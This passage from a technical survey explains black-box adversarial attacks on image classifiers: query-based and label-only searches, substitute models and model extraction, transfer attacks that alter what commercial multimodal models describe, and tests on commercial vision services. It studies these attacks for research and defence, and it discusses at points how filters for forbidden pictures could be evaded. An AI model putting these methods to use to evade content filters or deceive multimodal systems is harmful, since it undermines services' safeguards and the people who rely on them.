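2. Search along the line between it and the original. If the midpoint still gets the wrong label, move there. Otherwise search the other half. Repeating this locates the boundary, and each query halves the uncertainty.
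3. Send slightly different versions of the boundary picture and note which labels come back.
4. Use those labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, step further into the region of wrong answers, and search back towards the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the change fits the perturbation budget or the queries run out.

Suppose the toy attacker starts from a copy of the dog picture with the top-left pixel raised by 80, which the classifier labels "cat". The attacker searches back towards the original and finds that a rise of 10 is just enough to reach the boundary. From there, slightly raising either left-hand pixel gives "cat", while slightly raising either right-hand pixel gives "dog". The attacker now knows to raise the left-hand pixels and lower the right-hand ones.

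The attacker moves all four pixels by 10 in those directions, then searches back towards the original and finds the boundary at a change of +4 in the top-left pixel, +2 in the bottom-left and −2 in both right-hand pixels. One round has reduced the L2 size of the change from 10 to about 5.3, and the smallest possible size is 5. Neural networks are harder to attack this way because their boundaries curve and the attacker has to estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions.

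*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original while the label stays wrong. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), adds a gradient estimate. It averages random noise patterns much as Ilyas's method does, but weights each one by plus or minus one, depending on the label that comes back. The attacker learns whether a pattern helped, but not by how much.

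Other attacks search for a direction instead of walking along the boundary. Let g(v) be the distance from the original to the point where the label changes in direction v. The attacker wants the v with the smallest g(v). Calculating g(v) exactly takes a whole binary search, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better can take a single query. The attacker queries the point at distance g(v) in the new direction, and if the label is already wrong there, the new direction is better. SignOpt (2020) collects these yes-or-no answers for many random variations of v and combines them into one improved direction.

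### Searching over signs

An L∞ budget permits a simpler search. If the loss is roughly linear near the picture, the strongest change moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the attacker only has to decide which values go up and which go down. An attacker with the weights can take these signs from the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method, a standard white-box attack. Without the weights, the attacker has to search for the right list of d plus and minus signs, and for a picture with 3,072 values the number of possible lists has 925 digits.

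RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Gu published in 2020, searches this space by flipping blocks of signs. It begins with a plus sign for every value and measures the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs in half of the picture, keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer, and does the same with the other half. It continues with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

How well this works depends on how the blocks divide the picture. In the toy picture, the attacker needs plus signs on the left and minus signs on the right. If the halves are the two columns, flipping the right-hand column produces this pattern on the second trial, and the boundary is then at a change of 2.5 per pixel. If the halves are the two rows, each contains one pixel that should go up and one that should go down, so the effects of flipping a row cancel and the attacker learns nothing from either half. The attacker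 then has to try the pixels one by one, which brings the total to six trials.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, call this gain cancellation and designed an attack, DPAttack, to reduce it. It differs from RayS in two ways:

- **The starting signs.** RayS starts with a plus everywhere. DPAttack takes its signs from random noise that varies at the same spatial scales as the photograph itself, which costs no queries. On a standard network called ResNet-50, the boundary was on average at an L∞ distance of 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for ordinary Gaussian noise.
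- **The blocks.** The starting signs form stretches of neighbouring values that all go up or all go down. DPAttack flips whole stretches, or groups of them, instead of cutting the picture at fixed midpoints. On ImageNet, this replaces about 150,000 separate values with roughly 6,000 to 20,000 stretches.

The team tested each part separately with a limit of 500 queries. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, a search with fixed blocks succeeded on 75.5% of the pictures when it started with all plus signs and on 77.0% with DPAttack's full starting procedure. Adding the new blocks raised this to 85.5%. Against a network hardened by adversarial training, the new start reduced the fixed-block search's success rate from 45.0% to 37.0%, while the complete attack reached 50.5%. The new start therefore helped little or did harm unless the search also followed its pattern.

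### What the theory of sign search proves

Liu and colleagues also try to explain why sign search works at all, given that the attacker never sees a gradient. They begin with an attacker who picks lists of signs completely at random and hopes that one of them will have a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient. They conclude that

m ≥ −ln(δ) × e^(C·d·ζ²)

tries are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant of at least 1.

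For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072. With a target cosine of 0.1, a 50% chance of success and C = 1, the exponent is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. Multiplying e³⁰·⁷² (about 2.2 × 10¹³) by −ln(0.5) (about 0.69) gives about 1.5 × 10¹³, or 15 trillion tries. The paper misprints this as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200.

Fifteen trillion tries are enough according to the formula, but the attacker may need far fewer. An inequality in the same proof limits the chance of success on one try to e^(−15.36), about 1 in 4.7 million, so an even chance of success takes at least 3.2 million tries. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixel values, the usual normal approximation gives about 47 million. Each try also takes several queries, because a label-only attacker has to measure the distance to the boundary to know whether a direction is good. Blind sampling is hopeless even at the lowest of these figures,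 and for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the inequality limits the chance per try to below 1 in 10³²⁶.

Its weakness is that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. The averaging method of Ilyas and colleagues uses every answer and, by the approximation above, reaches the same cosine of 0.1 after about 62 queries. RayS also builds on earlier answers, since each flip it keeps becomes part of the direction it tests next. An attacker who combines the answers in some systematic way can feasibly reach a low cosine.

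For the block search in RayS, Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on how far the final signs agree with those of the gradient:

agreement ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ ÷ G) × (1 − ϖ)

Agreement here means the number of matching signs minus the number of wrong ones. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the slopes, ignoring their signs, and G is an upper limit on any single slope. ϖ is the total error from choosing blocks that were not the best available. In the toy picture, the slopes sum to 4 and the largest is 1, so with no selection errors the formula guarantees that all four signs are right. It guarantees less if a few pixels have much steeper slopes than the rest, and nothing if ϖ reaches 1.

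The theorem assumes that each round's error is small. It therefore shows that good choices in each round lead to a good final direction, but not that RayS makes good choices. In the example of the toy picture cut into rows, the first round gives the attacker no basis for choosing. The proof also treats the loss as roughly linear near the picture.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The team compared the search direction with the true gradient signs, which they could calculate because they had the models. Agreement rose as RayS used more queries, and it rose faster for DPAttack. In some networks, the signs of the steepest 2% of slopes change almost from one value to the next, so flipping whole stretches cannot get all of them right. The attack can still work because it needs only partial agreement. The team cite earlier work in which recovering the signs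 of the top 20–30% of slopes was enough for success rates above 70%.

### How many queries the attacks need

Liu and colleagues compared label-only attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures. The target was ResNet-50, the L∞ budget was 0.05, and any wrong label counted as success. The strongest competitor to their attack, DPAttack, was ADBA (2025), a variant of RayS that uses fewer queries because it compares two candidate directions at the same distance instead of measuring each one exactly. The DPAttack figures below are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack and counts the queries this takes toward its total. A second version has an unfair advantage because it used the block size that had performed best on average across the query budgets.

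With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of the pictures, ADBA on 22.5%, RayS on 16.5% and HopSkipJump on 6.0%. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack reached 97.5%, ADBA 93.5% and RayS 89.5%. With 5,000, all three reached 100%. The newer attack, DPAttack, therefore helps most when queries are scarce. Its lead over ADBA was 65 of the 200 pictures at 50 queries but only 8 at 1,000, and the smaller lead could partly be chance.

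HopSkipJump's success rate stayed near 20% even with 5,000 queries. This may understate its performance, because the developers of a rival attack ran it under a norm that favours sign search.

Success rates also depend on the target model. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of pictures, ADBA on 45.0% and RayS on 44.5%. With the same number of queries against a large CLIP model, which learned from pictures paired with text, DPAttack reached 78.5% and ADBA 61.0%, though on a different set of photographs. With 40,000 queries, both succeeded on practically every picture. These laboratory results are easier to interpret than the team's tests on commercial services because every attack targeted the same known model.

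The table combines these results with those of the older attacks. The ZOO row comes from Chen and colleagues, the rows for random directions come from Ilyas and colleagues, and the label-only rows, which have a limit of 1,000 queries, come from Liu and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Pictures | Size of change | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Untargeted | ImageNet | No fixed limit; mean L2 of 1.20 | At most 384,000 | 88.9% |
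| Random directions | All scores | Targeted | CIFAR-10 | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Mean 4,910 | 99.6% |
| Random directions | All scores | Targeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Mean 24,780 | 99.2% |
| Random directions | Top 10 scores | Targeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Mean 104,342 | 95.5% |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Untargeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Median 150 | 20.5% |
| RayS | Top label | Untargeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Median 226 | 89.5% |
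| ADBA | Top label | Untargeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Median 97 | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | Top label | Untargeted | ImageNet | L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Median 36 | 97.5% |

Only the four label-only rows are directly comparable, and their medians cover only successful attacks. HopSkipJump has a lower median than RayS only because it failed on most of the pictures. DPAttack needed 36 queries with labels alone, while the random-direction attacks needed thousands even though they had scores. This is mainly because DPAttack could end at any of 999 wrong labels, while the random-direction attacks had to reach a particular one. Liu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on these classifiers and acknowledge that their choice of starting signs does little to steer a picture towards a chosen class.

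Some pictures take far more queries than the median. DPAttack's mean in the same test was 131 queries, more than three times its median, so a minority of pictures used most of the queries. *BlackboxBench* found that pictures far from the decision boundary needed more queries with many different attacks. It also found that newer networks such as vision transformers, which have smoother boundaries, resist query attacks better than older ones such as ResNet-50. The median against a modern model would therefore probably be higher than the 36 queries measured on ResNet-50.

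Nobody has yet ranked all the current attacks in one test. *BlackboxBench* compares 29 query attacks under the same conditions, but its collection ends in 2023, before ADBA and DPAttack appeared. Liu and colleagues did not test CISA, the best label-only attack in *BlackboxBench*. Its best score-based attack, MCG, also uses a substitute model, so it does not rely on the target's answers alone.

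## How far does an attacker get with a substitute model?

An attacker who holds a substitute model can calculate its gradients directly instead of estimating the target's gradients through the API. Queries to the substitute are free, and the service receives nothing until the attacker submits the finished picture. The attack works only if it transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made for the substitute also fools the target.

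### Why adversarial examples transfer

Suppose the target is the toy four-pixel classifier, which scores the dog picture −10. The attacker's substitute gives the top row double weight, so it scores the picture −15. The substitute's scores differ from the target's, but its slopes have the same signs. If the attacker raises both left-hand pixels by 4 and lowers both right-hand pixels by 4, the substitute's score rises to +9 and the target's to +6, so both models classify the picture as a cat.

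A substitute that ignores the bottom row is less useful because it leads the attacker to change only the two upper pixels. A change of 4 raises the substitute's score from −5 to +3 but the target's only to −2, which is still "dog". With a change of 6, the target's score reaches +2 and the attack transfers. A substitute that only partly resembles the target can therefore be enough if the perturbation budget allows a larger change.

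Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for similarities between the decision boundaries of real models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They found that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. The boundaries were also close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones.

One objection is that similarity holds equally in both directions, but transfer often doesn't: examples made for model A may fool model B more often than examples made for B fool A. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) answers this objection by considering one picture and one adversarial example at a time, so that only the boundaries around that picture matter. But this answer comes close to restating the fact to be explained, because an example fools B exactly when it lies on the wrong side of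 B's boundary.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the gradients of substitute and target models on handwritten digits. The attack on the substitute was more like the best attack on the target when the two models' gradients pointed in more similar directions. The size of the target's gradients also matters, because the same change to an input moves the score further when the gradients are larger. However, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different models were almost at right angles, even though untargeted examples transferred between them.

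These findings may be compatible. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than five times better than chance. Attacks that average random directions make progress with gradient estimates whose cosine is about 0.1.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes a reason why models resemble each other. The paper defines non-robust features as patterns in pictures that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Because these patterns belong to the data, models trained on separate samples of similar data tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them fools every model that learned them. This account is more basic than the other two, since shared patterns would produce both similar gradients and nearby boundaries.

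This explanation also predicts that attacks should fail against a model that does not rely on such patterns. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that examples made on ordinary networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones, and that adversarially trained substitutes do worse than ordinary ones against undefended targets. Fenaux and colleagues studied the effect of matching the substitute to the target across 181 models.

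### Two ways to get a substitute

Without querying the target, the attacker can train a model on data similar to the target's or download a public one. The attacker can also collect some inputs, have the target label them, and train a substitute on those labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that this could work with few pictures and only the top label.

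Their attacker starts with, for example, ten pictures of each digit. The target labels them, and the attacker trains a first, poor substitute on them. The attacker then makes a new version of each picture by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for that label. The target labels these too, and the attacker trains again on the enlarged set. The new labels show how the target's answers vary around the old pictures. When the team used random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

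The set doubles every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the team let the set double for three rounds and then added only 400 pictures per round, which reduced the total after ten rounds to 3,600.

Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically on customers' data. The team uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and after 36 hours received access to a model with 94.97% accuracy. They did not know its architecture or weights, and the API returned only labels. They trained a substitute on a dataset expanded from 150 MNIST digits, and it reached 81.20% accuracy. They then altered 10,000 test digits using the substitute's gradients, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them.

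This was an important demonstration in 2016, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a modern image service. The team attacked a model in their own account, on an easy task. They allowed a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 13 in the ImageNet tests of label-only attacks. People could still read the digits, but that is a weaker condition than the change going unnoticed. The 84.24% also includes digits the model would have got wrong without the attack.

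The method's query efficiency has held up better. In similar tests on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, substitutes trained with 800 queries produced 10,000 altered digits, of which Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. A query attack needs new queries for every picture, while an attacker with a trained substitute can alter any number of pictures without further queries.

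### When is a poor copy good enough?

Training a substitute on the target's answers is a form of model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defines this as using query access to a model f to learn a model f̂ that closely approximates or matches f. The attacker in the paper might want to avoid the service's fees, learn about the training data, or prepare an evasion attack.

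For simple models, extraction can be a matter of solving equations. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then converts the result into a confidence p. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each answer gives one equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. A two-class model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are normally enough to find them. If the four-pixel classifier returned such a confidence, it would take five queries.

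Tramèr's team copied a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on the service BigML with 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. As in the MetaMind attack, the researchers had trained the targets in their own accounts. When they used only labels, they needed up to 100 times more queries for some model types. Researchers later used linear algebra in a related way to recover a layer of some commercial language models from the models' scores.

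Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues construct networks for which the number of queries needed to make an exact copy grows exponentially with the width. With 8-bit pixels, copying such a network only 30 units wide can take on the order of 256¹⁰ queries. This is a worst case, but the paper also gives reasons to expect that copies trained on a model's answers will remain imperfect.

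An evasion attacker does not need an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of quality:

- accuracy: the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly
- fidelity: the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label

Suppose the target mislabels 5 pictures out of 100. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 95% fidelity. A copy that repeats the five mistakes has 95% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Someone who wants to replace the service would prefer the first copy, while an evasion attacker would prefer the second. Jagielski's team note that an evasion attacker cares in particular about whether the copy agrees with the target on altered pictures, which a test on ordinary pictures does not measure.

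In the MetaMind experiment, the team built a second substitute starting from 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of the digits altered using it still fooled the target. In a test with traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy did at least as well as two with 71.42%.

A substitute is therefore good enough for evasion if, near the pictures the attacker wants to alter, enough of its gradient signs match the target's that a change within the budget fools the target. When Papernot and colleagues compared gradient signs on the digits, the substitute and the target agreed mostly on pixels in the centre of the picture, where the strokes are. The substitute can be badly wrong elsewhere without weakening the attack much.

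### A game against a whole family of classifiers

If queries are impossible, the attacker can prepare for many possible targets at once. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker knows only the family F to which the target belongs, such as networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains a generator g, a network that alters pictures, by solving

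max over g of min over f in F of E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ].

Here x is a picture with true label y, z is random noise that lets the generator g vary its attacks, and L is the classifier's loss. The generator may change a picture by at most ε. The attacker privately trains g to raise the loss and a classifier f to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The service takes no part in this training.

The generator commits first and the best classifier in the family responds, which reverses the order in Mądry's min-max objective. If that classifier has an average loss of v, every other classifier in the family has an average loss of at least v on the same attacks. The attacker therefore has a guarantee against any target in the family, even one it has never seen. The guarantee covers average loss, not the share of pictures that fool the target.

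Bose's team prove that the game has an equilibrium, with no advantage to either order of moves, under these conditions:

- The loss and the measure of distance are convex, as the usual choices are.
- The generator can represent any way of altering the pictures within ε.
- The family F is convex, so a weighted average of two of its classifiers also belongs to it.

The last condition holds for the family of all possible classifiers and for linear classifiers with fixed features. It fails for neural networks of a fixed architecture, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of that size can compute. Bose and colleagues argue that networks can approximate the equilibrium, but they have no proof that training reaches it.

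The linear case can be solved exactly. The best generator changes every pixel by ε, using the sign of the equilibrium classifier's weight on that pixel to choose the direction that counts against the true label. With the toy classifier's weights, it raises the left-hand pixels of a dog picture and lowers the right-hand ones, and does the opposite for a cat. This generator needs no randomness, but in general an equilibrium generator does.

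In the experiments, the attacker also trained the classifier to do well on ordinary pictures, since real targets do. The team tested untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to about 8 brightness steps. When the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture, and started from a VGG-16 network, targets with four other architectures misclassified 85% to 96% of the altered pictures, compared with 59% to 65% for the best rival attack. When the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training pictures, the advantage was much smaller, at 87.0% against 84.0%.

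The attack raised the error rate of Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 12.9% on unaltered pictures to only 21.6%. The generator had trained against ordinary classifiers, so the guarantee for the family it trained against was of little help against a model hardened by other means. Bose and colleagues left open how to scale the method to larger collections such as ImageNet.

### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

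A multimodal language model accepts pictures and text and answers in text. Its architecture and training data are usually secret, but the attacker can use public models that represent pictures in a similar way. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of CLIP. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.

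The attacker picks an original picture and a target picture whose content the model should describe instead. At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop of at least half of the original, enlarges it, and changes its pixels to move its embedding closer to the target's. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels. Cropping matters because it puts recognisable details of the target into many parts of the original. Matching whole pictures made the embeddings most similar on the substitutes but transferred worst, which suggests that the attack had fitted quirks of the substitutes.

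To judge success, the team had the same commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success. The rating instructions describe 0.3 to 0.5 as related but not highly similar, so the criterion is lenient. The team also checked how many hand-written keywords for the target picture appeared in the description. The table gives success rates under several criteria:

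| Criterion | Pictures | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.3 | 100 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 100 | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| All the keywords | 100 | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.3 | 1,000 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | 1,000 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.8 | 1,000 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

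The 95% success rate therefore means that GPT-4o usually described something related to the target picture, but rarely described the picture completely. The budget matters as much as the criterion for success. When the attacker could change pixels by at most 4 brightness steps instead of 16, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 26%.

Later attacks have kept working on newer models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) studies universal attacks, which apply the same change to many different pictures.

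*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack. On one version of GPT-5.6, the new attack succeeded on 55.7% and the better of two earlier attacks on 25.0%. When an attack fails on a new model, the reason may therefore be only that the attack is out of date. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to their using only the substitute's final layer, which makes them fit that model too closely.

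### Where transfer is unreliable

Transferred adversarial examples are much better at causing any mistake than at causing a specific one. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between network architectures at all. The attacks on multimodal models have done better, but mostly when a related description counts as success. Impersonating a particular employee requires an exact match, so the 13% for all keywords is probably a better guide to such tasks than the 95%.

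Differences in training are another obstacle. If attacks transfer because models learn patterns from shared data, they should transfer less well as the data diverge. The evidence for this is indirect, because commercial models differ in architecture and training method as well as data. But Li's team found that the choice of substitutes matters much more for some targets than others. Removing one of the three CLIP models reduced the success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot find out which substitutes are needed to attack it.

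The attacker also cannot confirm success beforehand. In the traffic-sign test by Papernot and colleagues, at least 98.98% of the altered pictures fooled the substitute, but only 64% to 69% fooled the target. When the target had been adversarially trained on changes of up to 0.3, 93.55% of altered digits fooled the substitute and 1.31% fooled the target. Fooling the substitute is therefore almost no evidence that a picture will fool the target. Comparing the two models' gradients would be more informative, but the attacker does not have the target's.

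How much a failed attempt matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. A malware author with only one attempt has no fallback if it fails. Someone with five forbidden pictures who needs only one to get through can submit them all. If each independently had a 29% chance of success, at least one would get through 82% of the time.

### Starting from the substitute and finishing with queries

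Hybrid attacks use the target's answers to correct the substitute's mistakes. Bose and colleagues describe some that make an adversarial example on a substitute and then start a query attack from it. If the example already fools the target, the attack ends after the first query. Otherwise the attacker continues from a picture that may be close to fooling the target.

In the toy example, starting from the substitute that ignored the picture's bottom row saves the attacker one query. The substitute's attack, with a change of 4, raised the target's score from −10 to −2. An attacker who sees this score knows that the change helped, so they keep it and also raise the bottom-left pixel by 4. On this second query, the score rises to +2 and the label changes to "cat", whereas the search by columns needed three queries.

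If the service returns only the label, the attacker sees "dog" after the failed attempt and can't tell how close it was. The attacker can enlarge the change computed on the substitute until the label flips, then search back to the boundary. In the toy picture, this gives a change of 5 in each upper pixel. The earlier label-only attack, which began by changing only the top-left pixel, met the boundary at a change of 10.

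An attacker can also use a substitute throughout the search to choose which changes to test first. A bad choice wastes a few queries, but the attacker can detect it from the target's answers, so a hybrid attack can tolerate a worse substitute than a pure transfer attack can. However, the service again receives queries it can record.

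## Do the attacks work on commercial services, and do real attackers use them?

Researchers have fooled commercial image services several times since 2017, and one attack from 2026 typically needed only about 20 queries per picture. It is much less clear whether criminals use such methods, but the evidence suggests they mostly evade classifiers with cruder tricks, partly because few of them need to keep their changes small.

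### Tests on commercial image services

In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues tried their random-direction attack on Google Cloud Vision, using one picture for each goal. In the untargeted attack, they used a photograph of a rifle that the service had given several labels, including "weapon" and "firearm". They suppressed the gun-related labels with an L∞ change of at most 0.1, or about 26 of the 255 brightness steps. In the targeted attack, they turned a photograph of a dog into a picture that looked like skiers but kept the label "dog".

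Two pictures show that an attack is possible but not how often it works, and the team didn't report how many queries either one took. In *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020), Goodman, Hao and colleagues considered the method's laboratory average of 104,342 queries per picture too expensive for a real attack.

Goodman's team, at the Chinese company Baidu, instead trained a substitute model on the target service's answers, as Papernot's team had done. Their attack alters a picture so that the substitute's representation of its content is as far as possible from that of the original, while the fine visual detail stays close to the original. They report that it evaded the image classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai more than 90% of the time. It sent only one or two queries per picture, not counting those used to train the substitute. The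 team did not state how many pictures they tested, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 90% figure is.

In the most recent of these tests, published in 2026, Liu and colleagues ran two label-only attacks, ADBA and their own DPAttack, on four services. Neither attack needs a substitute model or scores. The researchers drew photographs at random from ImageNet and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the success rates for two perturbation budgets, with DPAttack's median number of queries in brackets.

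| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% (23) | 99% | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% (21) | 68% | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% (23) | 56% | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% (21) | 80% | 99% (16) |

The team used registered accounts and paid the fees. Because the fees were high, the team tested only one rival attack. They acknowledged that the tests might technically breach the services' terms.

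These services look easier to fool than a laboratory model. Against ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on only 55% of pictures with 50 queries and the smaller budget. Against the commercial services, with the larger budget, its successful attacks took a median of 15 to 17 queries. DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose its block size before the main search begins, so at least half of these successes came during this preparation or just after it.

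One possible reason is that a labelling service can give several correct answers. It might give "dog", "mammal" and "snout" nearly equal scores for the same photograph, so a slight change to the photograph could put a different correct label on top. If such changes counted as successes, the table overstates how often the services were wrong. Ilyas's team ruled this out in their own test by requiring a change of meaning, so turning "tabby cat" into "Persian cat" would not have counted.

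All three teams fooled Google's service, over a period of about nine years. Whatever Google changed in its model during that time did not remove the weakness. The tests cannot show whether the service became harder to fool, because each team used different pictures, attacks and criteria. Results on the other services too apply only to the model the provider was running on the day of the test.

### How a live service differs from a laboratory model

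A laboratory classifier gives each picture exactly one label from a fixed list. When Ilyas's team attacked Google Cloud Vision, it had several thousand labels, and Google did not publish the list. The number of labels the service returned varied from picture to picture, and their scores were apparently not probabilities. An attacker therefore has to decide what to measure before starting to search for an adversarial example.

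For the rifle, the team minimised

the highest score among all returned labels that mean something like "gun".

Suppose a service returns "rifle" with a score of 0.95, "firearm" with 0.93 and "weapon" with 0.90. An attack that lowers only the score of "rifle" leaves "firearm" at the top of the list. An attack that minimises the highest of the three scores works on whichever label is currently strongest, until all of them are low. Changing the top label may not be enough to evade a filter, because a website might block every picture that has "weapon" anywhere in its list of labels. The attacker would then have to remove that label from the list.

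Targeted attacks are also difficult because the attacker may not know whether the label they want exists. Ilyas's team avoided this by starting from a photograph that already had that label.

Live services also process pictures before classifying them, for example by resizing them. An attacker who searches through the API does not need to know the details, since every answer already reflects this processing. But the attack may fail if the attacker uploads the finished picture to a website that compresses pictures before passing them to the service, because the model then receives a picture that the attacker never tested.

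An attacker can prepare for such changes, but doing so takes many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues made ten adversarial examples designed to keep working when someone rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees. On average, 95.7% of random rotations still produced the chosen label. The attack needed an average of 3.78 million queries per picture, about 150 times as many as their ordinary targeted attack on ImageNet, even though it had twice the perturbation budget.

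Providers can also replace the model without telling customers. An update during an attacker's search can make new answers inconsistent with old ones, and a later update can stop a finished adversarial example from working. Label-only attacks are especially vulnerable to later updates because the examples they produce tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label.

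### Do the changes pass unnoticed?

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, examined whether altered pictures survive compression, evade an automatic detector and escape people's attention. They used a network on their own computers in place of a live service, and compared four score-based attacks that tried to make it label cats as dogs:

- SimBA tests small changes of fixed size, one pixel value at a time.
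- SimBA-DCT does the same with wave-like patterns that spread across the picture.
- Square Attack changes randomly placed squares.
- ECLIPSE, the team's own attack, estimates slopes at a sample of pixels and blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. A substitute model indicates which parts of the picture matter most.

For the detector, the table gives the probability that it rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

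| Attack | Score fell by less than 0.3 after JPEG compression | Survived compression | Detector | People saw no alteration or a slight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

The paper's conclusion describes the 89% for ECLIPSE as adversarial success after compression, which is too generous. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" exceeds 0.5, so a picture could finish with a score of about 0.2 after compression and still count toward the 89%. Fewer than one picture in five met the stricter standard of losing less than 0.05 from its score.

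For the last column, 127 people rated pictures on a scale from "not altered" to "very much visible". More than half chose "very much visible" for pictures from SimBA and Square Attack. These pictures had an L∞ budget of 0.05, which was also the smaller budget in Liu's tests on commercial services, so an attack can stay within a commonly used budget and still be obvious.

People would probably notice alterations less often in ordinary life than in the survey, which asked them to look for alterations. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples were suspicious even of unaltered pictures. But the team ran the compression and detector tests with a budget of 0.1, twice as large as in the survey, so the study does not show that the same ECLIPSE pictures would pass all three tests. ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, and Panebianco's team expect that a real attacker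 would have to spread them over several accounts.

### Do attackers need small changes at all?

How visible a change is matters only to an attacker who has something to hide from a human observer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. Goodfellow, who called the norm-limited contest a toy game, co-wrote the paper.

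Gilmer's team classify attackers by what they have to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | No compelling case found |
| The content of a given original | Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
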